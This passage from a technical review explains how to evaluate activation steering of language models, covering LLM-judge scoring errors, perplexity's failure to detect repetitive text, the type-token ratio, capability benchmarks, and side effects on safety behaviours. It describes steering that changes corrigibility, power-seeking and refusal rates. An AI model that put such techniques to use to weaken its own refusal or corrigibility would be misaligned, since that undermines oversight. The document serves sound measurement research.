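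In an example from Hundia and colleagues, a judge gave a positive score for the target concept to text that had broken down. They steered a Gemma model towards corrigibility and asked whether it would accept a change to its writing style. At α = 2 it agreed in normal English, and the judge scored the answer +5 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. At α = 10 it agreed and then kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge still scored this answer +3 for corrigibility, with a fluency score of 0.

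The reply does open by agreeing, so +3 is a defensible score for whether corrigibility is present, but reporting it without the fluency score is misleading. Hundia and colleagues therefore kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 replies scored at least 1 for fluency.

Another example from Hundia and colleagues shows that a judge can give a neutral-sounding reply an extreme score even when the scale has a neutral point. Panickssery and colleagues had rated behaviours from 0 to 10, with the opposite behaviour at 0 and no obvious score for a neutral reply. Hundia and colleagues changed the scale to −5 to 5 for behaviours that have an opposite, so that 0 could mean neutral. They then offered the unsteered model a small reward now or a larger one in a year. It replied that it was an AI and didn't want rewards, and the judge gave this −5, the score for a clear long-term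 outlook.

With steering, the model took the smaller reward and scored +5. The measured change was 10 points, but it would have been 5 if the first reply had been rated neutral. The likely cause is the judge's prompt, which describes both ends of the scale but leaves out that 0 means neutral.

Small decisions in the code can also bias the scores. If Hundia and colleagues couldn't extract a number from the judge's answer after three retries, they recorded a 0. On their 0-to-5 hallucination scale, a 0 means the reply is entirely accurate, so a technical failure counts as an accurate reply.

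All of these mistakes except the last clearly make steering look better than it was. Jørgensen and Hansen found a mistake that makes it look worse. Several of the steered replies they read matched the concept label, or came close to it, but had a concept score of 0. They don't report how many replies they read, so we can't estimate how common this is. They suggest giving the judge some worked examples, since the rubric by Wu and colleagues contains none.

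Wu and colleagues may have published a similar case. When strongly steered towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", a model answered a question about natural selection with a passage about sunshine, laughter and picnics. The passage is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance to the question, roughly the reverse of what a reader would expect. But all three of its ratings match those of the previous example, so this could be a printing error rather than a judging error.

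A judge's mistakes affect anything researchers calculate from its verdicts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, recorded the lowest strength at which each concept appeared in the model's reply. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of replies that lack the concept, and its errors are independent. Over ten strengths that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and the strength that produced the first one would be recorded as the lowest that worked.

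Gao and colleagues found that inputs with similar activation differences didn't start to show the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.03, which they take as evidence that success on an individual input is hard to predict. They may be right, but random mistakes by the judge would also pull the correlation towards zero.

### What human raters can settle

You can check a judge by having people rate some of the same replies. Xenos and colleagues ran a blind study in which 23 people rated 296 replies for concept, fluency and relevance. These ratings put the steering methods in the same order as the ratings from the judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

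This is good evidence for the ranking, but weaker evidence that the judge can detect the concept. A ranking of methods averages over many replies, so the judge can get the ranking right while misjudging many of them. The ranking also used a score that combines all three ratings. If one method produces much less fluent text than another, people and the judge will probably agree on the order even if they disagree about which replies contain the concept.

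Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether the judge, GPT-4o-mini, favours some steering methods more than people do. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates gave some more generous ratings than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence of favouritism. With so few ratings, the trial could easily have missed a moderate bias.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Suppose each person's rating is a shared view plus some personal noise, and two people's ratings have a correlation of r. A perfect judge, which always gave the shared view, would have a correlation of only √r with any one person. If r = 0.5, that is about 0.71, so a judge that has a correlation of 0.7 with a single rater is close to the maximum.

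Averaging over several raters removes some of the noise and raises the limit. The average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and the highest correlation a judge can reach with that average is the square root of this. For five people and r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.83 and the limit is 0.91. The same 0.7 now leaves considerable room for improvement. We can't interpret a correlation between a judge and people without knowing how well the people agreed and how many of them rated each reply.

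In this example, a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other would be about as useful as one more rater, but less reliable than the average of five, even though people also often argue that this much agreement is good enough. It could also be worse than another person in an important way, because a judge that counts "cold" as evil will repeat that error in thousands of replies, while different people's errors tend to cancel out.

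Simple percentages of agreement can be even more misleading. If people find the concept in 5 replies out of 100, a judge that always answers no will agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the judge that always answers no, both kinds of agreement are 0.95 and kappa is 0.

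Measures of agreement can't show whether the raters were asked the right question. If five people are told that any word linked to evil counts as evidence of the concept, they may all count "cold", and a judge that also counts it will score highly for agreeing with them.

### Choosing a judge and checking it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared four models as judges. Three were trained to follow instructions and produced similar curves, though they came from different families (Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and ranged from 7 to 12 billion parameters. The fourth, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and no such training, was unreliable. So a judge doesn't need to be very large, but it must be able to follow the rubric.

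Agreement between judges is less reassuring if they all received the same badly worded question. A second judge is most useful if it comes from a different developer and didn't help write the examples used to make the steering vector. Reading the replies the two judges disagree on is often more informative than calculating how often they disagree.

The rubric should define what the concept includes and which similar things don't count. It should also give an example of every score, including neutral ones, and explain how to score a reply that starts well but becomes incoherent. The researcher can revise the rubric freely on one set of replies, but should stop changing it before rating the separate set used for the final results.

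Human raters, like the judge, shouldn't get extra information about the replies. They should see steered and unsteered replies in random order, without being told the method, the steering strength or the judge's score. They will still recognize some steered replies, since one that repeats a phrase 40 times has obviously been strongly steered.

The replies that people check should come from the experiment itself. Wu and colleagues had labelled texts on which to test their judge, but GPT-4o-mini or an unsteered model wrote all of them, so its 93% doesn't tell us how well it copes with steered text. A useful sample would contain:

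- unsteered replies, and steered ones from every method and strength that the researcher plans to compare, including strengths that damage the text;
- replies with each score from the judge, since a sample of only its successes can't reveal false negatives;
- replies that use the concept's vocabulary without the concept, such as hard negatives, quotations and denials;
- refusals and neutral answers, if the target is a behaviour;
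- broken text that contains words related to the concept.

The last three kinds may be rare, so the researcher will probably have to look for them. The researcher should then keep these examples separate from a random sample, because only the random sample can show how often the judge makes mistakes in practice.

Each condition also needs a large enough sample. If the judge flags none of 30 replies that people have found to lack the concept, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 such replies, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

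With estimates of s and f, the researcher can rearrange the formula from the start of this section to correct the detector's result:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 45% of the steered replies. If the researcher measured f on ordinary text and got 0.1, the corrected share is 44%, and steering still seems to work very well. If they measured f on steered text and got 0.4, the corrected share is 10%, the same as without steering.

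## Does low perplexity show that the text is still fluent?

A reply can mention the Forth Bridge in every sentence and still be unreadable, so researchers also need to measure fluency. An LLM judge can rate it from 0 to 2, but perplexity takes less compute. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity as the standard check in steering studies. Low perplexity is poor evidence of fluency, however, because steering often damages text by making it repetitive, and repetitive text tends to have low perplexity.

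### How perplexity works

A language model can score any text by giving each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 10 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens.

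Low perplexity doesn't show that the text is still fluent, because a repetitive loop can have lower perplexity than a well-written sentence. Suppose a steered model gets stuck on "the Bridge of the Bridge of the Bridge". Once the pattern is established, the scoring model might give each new token a probability of 0.9, so the loop's perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the tokens in a well-written sentence about the bridge have a geometric-mean probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10.

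Text can also have low perplexity because it is ordinary. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used a small GPT-2 model to score personal narratives and AI rewrites of them. The originals averaged a perplexity of 22.8, and GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 17.7. The rewrites were easier for GPT-2 to predict, which doesn't make them better.

### Which model does the scoring?

Perplexity works well for comparing language models on a fixed set of texts. Every model scores the same words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. In steering evaluations, the scoring model usually stays the same and the text changes.

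Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why this matters. They studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, but their argument applies to any generated text. For texts of L tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is

(H + D) / L

where H is the entropy of the generated texts, a measure of their variety, and D is the divergence between their distribution and the scoring model's. With a fixed collection of text, H is a constant and only the divergence differs between models. With generated text, steering can lower perplexity by making the text more natural to the scoring model, which reduces D, or by making the model write the same few things repeatedly, which reduces H. The lowest possible perplexity belongs to a model that always writes the one text the scorer considers most probable.

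If the steered model scores its own samples, D is zero and perplexity measures only variety. If steering made the model repeat one sentence endlessly, it would still get an almost perfect score.

The unsteered model is a more sensible choice for scoring the text, but its score measures how much the text differs from what that model normally writes. A pasta recipe that ends with a view of the Forth Bridge should be unusual, since that was the purpose of steering. Using an outside model avoids tying the score to what the unsteered model normally writes, but it will still give high probabilities to text that repeats the same phrases in a loop.

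Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that perplexity under the unsteered model can be lower for text that is more broken. They steered a small Qwen model with three SAE features at once. Perplexity, converted from average log-probabilities, was about 1.4 without steering and 6.3 at a strength of 500. It fell to 3.8 at a strength of 1,000, even though a simple detector of loops and very short replies flagged every reply at that strength and none at 500.

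Perplexity was still higher than normal in that case, so a strict limit would have caught the problem. But a limit did not catch the broken text caused by another feature, which made the model write strings such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The average negative log-probability rose only from 0.33 to 0.41, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had set the limit in advance at twice the baseline. Their loop detector also missed these strings, because commas separated the repeated words.

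The same limit rejected text in which the model used a contemplative voice instead of its usual disclaimers about being an AI. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the measure "runs backwards" because it accepts repetition and rejects real changes of style. Their evidence that it accepts repetition is strong. Their evidence that it wrongly rejects changes of style is weaker, because only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition by their own test.

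### A test across 48 conditions

Macocco and colleagues checked whether perplexity agrees with ratings of fluency. They used three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3 3B, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one trained further to follow requests).

The team tried to make each model write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf and the colour blue. It compared a prompt ("You are a chatbot that specializes in…"), light fine-tuning, and three kinds of steering: CAA, ITI and Linear AcT. Linear AcT shifts and rescales activations to resemble those from texts about the concept. For each combination of model, method and concept, the team generated 1,000 continuations, each up to 100 tokens long, of generic requests such as "Tell a story".

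A 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rated the text on a version of the rubric by Wu and colleagues. The team checked these ratings by scoring 1,200 outputs themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the request. The last figure is low largely because the judge gave full marks to replies that only elaborated on the request, such as a definition of the word "belief" when the request was to explain a belief.

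On base models, steering that successfully inserted a concept made the text much less fluent and much less relevant to the request. Prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more clearly about the concept. On instruction-tuned models, steered text stayed fluent, but mostly because steering had barely changed it. In a separate task, steering reduced toxic language more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning did.

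The team then compared the fluency ratings with perplexity, measured with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and with the type-token ratio, which is the number of unique words in a text divided by the total number of words. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the conditions in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The correlation with the fluency ratings was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio.

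When steered towards carrots, SmolLM3 wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Six of that sentence's ten words are unique, so its type-token ratio is 0.6. The ratio falls to 0.3 when the sentence appears twice and to 0.06 when it appears ten times. Perplexity also falls as the loop continues, but lower perplexity counts as an improvement.

Fluent text can have high perplexity. Macocco and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned Qwen model that had to describe a sound with socks as its concept. It wrote, "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". They also list perplexities for several other examples:

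| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", continued | 4.29 |
| A plain description of the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a young rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop has the lowest score and a grammatical question has the highest. The question's score is high partly because the question is short and gives the scorer little context for predicting the word "carrot".

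### What a correlation of zero leaves open

Perplexity can be informative about fluency even when their rank correlation is 0. Suppose five conditions have perplexities of 2, 6, 12, 30 and 200, and fluency scores of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The rank correlation is 0, but the text is worst at both extremes. The pattern is less clear in the real data, since Macocco and colleagues found good and bad text at both extremes, but very high or very low perplexity could still be a useful warning.

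The 48 data points are also averages, one for each combination of model and method, with no intervention counted as a method. Half come from instruction-tuned models, which tended to write text that was more fluent but had higher perplexity. Mixing them with base models could hide a relationship that exists within a single model. A strong correlation between averages doesn't guarantee that you can use the type-token ratio to identify individual bad replies.

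The judge's instructions give repetitive text as an example of what deserves a 0 for fluency. This is reasonable, but it makes the judge's scores more likely to agree with a measure of repetition such as the type-token ratio. The ratio also benefits because most of the failures were repetitive. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be as useful for future methods that damage text in subtler ways.

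### How the type-token ratio fails

The type-token ratio doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling the words of a pasta recipe would make the recipe useless without changing the ratio.

Text can have low perplexity and high variety without being fluent. Franca and Tong built a generator that lists the 400 most common tokens from a collection of web text, repeating the list until it reaches 1,024 tokens. The first 400 tokens are all different, so the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens would be 1 over that stretch. The full output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 35.3 for text from an ordinary trained language model. Its word entropy, another measure of variety within a text, was higher than that of real text. The perplexity is probably so low because the model that computes it can predict the second and third passes through the list by copying the first.

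Franca and Tong tried four LLM judges, and three ranked this generator below every trained model. But a judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect when a model gives everyone the same excellent reply, so Franca and Tong recommend also measuring how much the replies differ from each other.

The ratio of unique words to total words also usually falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing is good, because words such as "the" and "of" soon repeat. A 20-word answer with 17 unique words scores 0.85, and a 400-word answer with 180 unique words scores 0.45. Researchers should therefore compare equal lengths of text, such as the first 100 words of each reply. They should also compare replies to the same requests, because recipes and lists of instructions repeat more words than stories do.

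Detectors for repeated phrases can help, but one measure isn't enough. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) sets separate limits on the repetition of single words, pairs and four-word sequences. In one condition tested by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the loop detector flagged none of the replies, although their average type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) was 35% of normal. In another, it flagged 31% of the replies, although the average ratio was 95% of normal.

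### One wrong word in a thousand

Perplexity can also miss errors because it averages over all the tokens. If 999 tokens in a text have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is about 1.008. The improbable token could be a word that appears where "not" should be, and the omission could reverse the meaning of the answer.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a result of this kind for a large class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a model can copy some endlessly growing string of zeros and ones correctly, with complete certainty at every step, then every sufficiently long version of that string has a one-digit variant that the model copies wrongly. Yet the perplexity of the variant's correct copy approaches 1, the best possible score, as the string grows. Changing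 one digit in a very long input barely changes the model's predictions, so the model still writes the original string, and averaging hides the one digit it got wrong.

In another experiment, they trained a small model to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and saved copies of it during training. On strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of perplexity was −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, eight times as long as any in training, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

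These experiments measured perplexity on correct answers, but steering studies usually measure it on whatever the model wrote. The experiments therefore don't measure how often perplexity misjudges steered text. They are still a reason to be careful about relying on perplexity, because steering also puts a model in unfamiliar conditions.

### What perplexity can still detect

Very high perplexity is good evidence that text has become incoherent. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) tested a method that pushes a model towards an author's style by changing its output probabilities rather than its activations. With *Don Quixote* as the target, perplexity under the original model rose from 43 with no push to over 2,400 at the strongest settings, a change large enough to interpret without a subtler measure of fluency.

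In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, perplexity also revealed a failure that the loop detector mostly missed. When they suppressed three features together, some recipes kept their layout but contained invented words and codes, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". The detector flagged 4% of the replies in that condition, while the average negative log-probability was 4.4 times its normal value.

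Perplexity is most useful alongside a measure of repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two in one score, which rises with the share of distinct word pairs and falls with perplexity. Reporting them separately is more informative, because a low combined score could mean either repetitive text or nonsense.

### Penalising divergence from the unsteered model

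Researchers could instead penalise the divergence D between the steered and unsteered models' predictions, which removes the direct reward for low variety. But this also penalises the change they wanted, because D measures how much steering changed the model overall.

Suppose the steered model is about to mention the bridge with probability 0.5, where the unsteered model would have done so with probability 0.001. If we group all the other tokens together, the divergence at that point is

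0.5 log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.76.

Suppose the steered model is in a loop and continues it with probability 0.9. The unsteered model, given the same looping text, might continue it with probability 0.85, so the divergence is only about 0.01. A penalty on the average divergence would therefore penalize a sensible mention of the bridge far more than another repetition of the loop.

A small divergence from a fluent model, measured over whole replies, is some evidence that the text is still fluent, but it doesn't show that steering worked, because a vector that does nothing has a divergence of zero. Divergence is more useful for checking that a steering vector and its matched control disturb the model equally.

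### Where the reply stops

Every experiment limits how many tokens the model can write, and the limit can change the measured perplexity. Suppose a reply starts with 100 good tokens that have a geometric-mean probability of 0.1, then falls into a loop in which each token has a probability of 0.9. With a limit of 100 tokens, the reply is cut off before the loop starts, and its perplexity is 10. With a limit of 1,000, the loop lowers the perplexity to about 1.4, so the reply seems more fluent.

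Macocco and colleagues limited texts to 100 tokens and found that a limit of 300 made little difference to their comparisons. Much longer texts can deteriorate further. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a small Llama model endlessly continues a sea story based on a Joseph Conrad novella, while steering moves the story between calm and storm. One passage ended by repeating "sailors" again and again, despite a setting that discourages repetition.

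An LLM judge classed 65% of passages as degenerate with ordinary steering and 50% without it. The judge counted passages that lapsed into chatbot replies or drifted away from the story, as well as incoherent ones. Degenerate passages also made later ones more likely to be degenerate. When the previous ten passages were all clean, 82% of new passages were clean, compared with 28% when the previous ten were all degenerate. A test that generates one short passage from a clean prompt would miss most of this degeneration.

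Steering can also make replies longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion increased the average reply length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. This increase could come from more thorough answers or from answers that run on until they reach the token limit. To tell which, researchers need to report the limit and the share of replies that reached it, with and without steering, and read some of the replies that didn't finish.

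## What else did the intervention change?

Concept and fluency scores measure only replies to prompts where researchers wanted the concept to appear. They don't measure whether steering also made the model worse at arithmetic or quicker to agree with the user. To find these off-target effects, researchers have to give the model other tasks, with and without steering, and compare the results.

### The same questions twice

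Most of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The steered and unsteered models should answer the same questions, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out.

Suppose a model answers 171 questions. It gets 110 right without steering and 106 right with it. Going through them one by one, the researcher finds that steering turned 12 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones. The change in accuracy is (8 − 12)/171, or −2.3 percentage points. If b answers got worse and c got better out of n, the standard error of the change is

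√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here is about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −7.5 to +2.8 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 171 questions, it would have been twice as wide.

The interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of 7 points. A loss of 4.7 points fits the result just as well as no loss does, since both are 2.3 points from the estimate. To argue that steering did no serious harm, the researcher should decide in advance how big a loss would matter, say 2 points, and then show that the whole interval is above −2. That takes a bigger test, with about 4,500 questions for an interval of ±1 point if answers kept changing at the same rate.

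Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. If steering breaks 30 correct answers and fixes 30 wrong ones, the model becomes much less predictable for anyone who relied on the first 30. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) therefore counts improved and worsened problems separately. Stronger interventions often changed more outcomes, some for the better and some for the worse. If the model samples its answers at random, some will change even without steering, so it helps to run the unsteered model twice and count the changes between those runs too.

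### What a knowledge quiz misses

Researchers probably use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, most often for this, and its results usually suggest little damage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that in work by Panickssery and colleagues, steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5%, and took this as evidence that steering hadn't caused general damage. However, one of its models scored 22.0% on MMLU without steering. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the exam could detect almost no loss of knowledge in that model.

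A steered model can be damaged and still score well on a multiple-choice exam. Researchers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, so the model writes nothing. An answer counts as correct as long as the right letter is more probable than the other three, and the tone and style of the model's writing don't affect the score.

Errors also can't build up in a one-letter answer. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, a one-letter answer is almost unaffected, but a 200-token solution has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of containing at least one such error.

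In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) built CAA vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and used them to steer two Qwen models and one Llama model in both directions. The measured change in capability sometimes depended on the test. Steering Llama 8B towards corrigibility lowered its MMLU score by 0.8 points, but lowered its score by 6.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that require a worked solution. Steering Qwen 14B away from self-awareness raised its MMLU score by 0.1 points but lowered its score by 9.5 points on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a short answer instead of recognising it in a list. These were the widest gaps among 18 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and in several others the scores changed by similar amounts.

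*Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses written GSM8K solutions as its main test of capability. It includes MMLU only for contrast and calls it "dose-blind", presumably because the score hardly changes with steering strength.

Some long answers never finish, and researchers have to decide how to score them. *Steering Under Compression* counts an answer as a failure if it reaches 2,048 tokens without ending or gets stuck repeating itself, and warns that such failures aren't random. Suppose 20 of 100 steered answers never finish and 60 of the other 80 are correct. Accuracy is 75% if the researcher drops the unfinished answers and 60% if the researcher counts them as wrong. If the unsteered model scored 70%, dropping them makes a 10-point loss look like a 5-point gain.

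Damage can also depend on how far into an answer the model is, so averages over whole answers can't rule out a late breakdown. *VERS* (2026) checked for this by steering a reasoning model away from expressing doubt at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. Later tokens can attend to every altered activation, so the changes might have accumulated until the model broke down. But steering removed at least 99% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell as the answer went on.

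### An exam with written reasoning

MMLU is a more demanding test if the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used it this way to test Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in plain language, and the tool selects SAE features and sets how strongly to activate them.

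The team asked for 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, and tested each on the same 171 questions, three from each MMLU subject. An LLM judge rated the written reasoning for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

| Model and method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
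| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

The paper's headline drop for Llama 8B, from 66% to 46%, compares Auto Steer with prompting. Compared with the unsteered model, the loss is 17.8 points for Llama 8B and 12.1 for Llama 70B. Both losses are still very large for an average gain in behaviour of about half a point.

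The averages cover a wide range of scores. Llama 8B scored 60.8% with Auto Steer set to "concise". With the equally harmless-sounding setting "educational", it scored 24.7%, about the same as guessing.

Asking for the same behaviours in a prompt didn't reduce accuracy, so being funny or supportive doesn't seem to have made the steered models fail. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted models also showed less of the behaviour. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from formatting errors, since the team marked an answer wrong if it wasn't in the required tag. They report that missing tags usually came with incoherent reasoning. The answer is useless to a user either way, but a missing tag is weaker evidence that the model has lost knowledge.

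Sprejer and colleagues tested only the steering strength that Goodfire recommends. Half that strength might have kept most of the effect and avoided most of the damage.

### Trade-off curves

Researchers test a range of steering strengths (α) and plot the target effect against the side effects. The resulting trade-off curve allows fair comparisons between methods whose values of α aren't comparable. If two methods reach the same concept score, the one with smaller side effects is better at that score.

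Yang and colleagues drew such curves for 23 methods with SteerScope, their suite of 15 measures. Nineteen of the methods alter activations, two use prompts, and two use fine-tuning. Of the 15 measures, one is the concept score. Three describe the method itself: how well its effect carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets. The remaining eleven measure side effects.

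| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Writing | Fluency; relevance to the request |
| Capabilities | MMLU; language understanding (SuperGLUE); maths (MATH); obeying explicit instructions (IFEval) |
| Truthfulness and bias | Choosing true statements over common misconceptions (TruthfulQA); social bias when the text settles the answer, and when it doesn't (BBQ) |
| Safety | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer; share of harmless requests that the model refuses |

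To combine these, Yang and colleagues convert each change into a fraction of the measure's full range:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range.

They reverse the sign for measures such as bias, where a lower score is better, so a positive d always means steering made things worse. The range is 2 for fluency and relevance and 1 for everything else. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 therefore counts as 0.1, and so does a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50%. The composite score is the plain average of the eleven values, so improvements on some measures can cancel losses on others.

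The experiments covered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths. Tests that needed few resources covered 500 concepts, and more demanding ones covered 50. Side effects generally increased with the concept score. Methods that learn their intervention through training usually had a better trade-off between the two than methods such as difference-in-means.

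A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the steering strength from token to token. At the strength that gave the best overall score, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. The eleven measures got worse by an average of 11% of their range in the smaller model and 12% in the larger one.

In the main result from the first section, no activation method beat the main prompting baseline on concept score without a higher composite cost. In that baseline, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers place it before the request. But A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt in a separate test on English requests with the larger model, raising the concept score by 1.41 compared with 1.08. It also lowered relevance more, by 0.20 compared with 0.04. A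 user who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers might reasonably accept the larger loss of relevance.

Equal weights are arbitrary. For example, they make social bias count twice as much as maths, because BBQ supplies two of the eleven measures. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no other method beat the prompt on both concept score and composite cost. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The result therefore doesn't depend on equal weights, though it could fail for someone who cares about only one or two side effects.

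Yang and colleagues computed the confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data and recalculating the result. They resampled whole concepts instead of single answers, and kept each concept's results at different strengths together. This is sensible, because 20 questions answered with the same vector aren't 20 independent tests of steering. But the intervals don't include the variation from retraining the vectors or from generating and judging new replies.

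Both models are small and from the same family. Every single-layer method acted on layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. Some methods might have had a better curve at another layer. The judge rated replies of at most 128 tokens, and the maths problems came from the easiest level of the MATH benchmark, so SteerScope could underestimate the damage to long or difficult reasoning.

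### General damage and entanglement

Steering can change other behaviours in two different ways. It can cause general damage, where the altered activations are so unusual that the model does many things worse. The vector can also move a related concept along with the target, which researchers call entanglement. For example, in the experiment by Durmus and colleagues, steering with the abortion feature also shifted Claude's answers about immigration. Entanglement can even improve a score, and it can happen at strengths too low to make the text less fluent.

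Reversing the vector helps to distinguish damage from pushing the model too far from a change in a related concept. Pushing too far should hurt in either direction, but if a vector moves a related concept one way, its reverse should move that concept the other way. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved the model's scores on off-target tests. When they reversed the vectors, some of the gains on MMLU disappeared or became losses. If any small disturbance had been enough to help, the reversed vectors should have helped too. They ran this check only on the smaller model and MMLU.

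If a score changes by A at steering strength +α and by B at −α, then (A + B)/2 is a rough estimate of the part of the change that doesn't depend on direction, and (A − B)/2 is a rough estimate of the part that reverses.

In Li and Kasneci's results, steering Llama 8B towards corrigibility lowered its GSM8K score by 6.8 points, and steering it away lowered the score by 3.8. The shared part of the change is −5.3 and the reversing part is only −1.5, which looks mostly like general damage. Steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its TriviaQA score by 1.1 points, and steering it away lowered the score by 9.5, so the shared part is −4.2 and the reversing part is 5.3. Here entanglement may matter at least as much as general damage. The split is approximate because a model can also be more fragile in one direction than in the other.

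### Side effects on safety behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for entanglement among safety-related behaviours. Their 18 datasets covered nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, morality and political views, and social behaviours such as flattery. They steered three small models with five methods to change refusal, hallucination or bias, then measured every other area.

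They score success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so going from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5. For side effects, they square the change on each of the other datasets, average the squares and take the square root:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²).

If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, entanglement is 0.1, whereas an average like the one in SteerScope would be zero. Counting changes in both directions suits a search for unexpected changes, since a shift in political views is a side effect whichever way it goes. But squares are never negative, so random error adds to the total. A vector that did nothing would still score about 0.03 if each measured change had a random error of 0.03.

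Siu and colleagues found the most side effects in social behaviours, which got worse by up to 76%, and in moral and political judgement. Steering that reduced refusals often affected answers to simple moral questions, in one case making them worse by 26%. Steering to reduce hallucination moved political views up to 28% to the left in one model and up to 25% to the right in another. Side effects measured in one model may therefore be a poor guide to the same procedure's effects in another.

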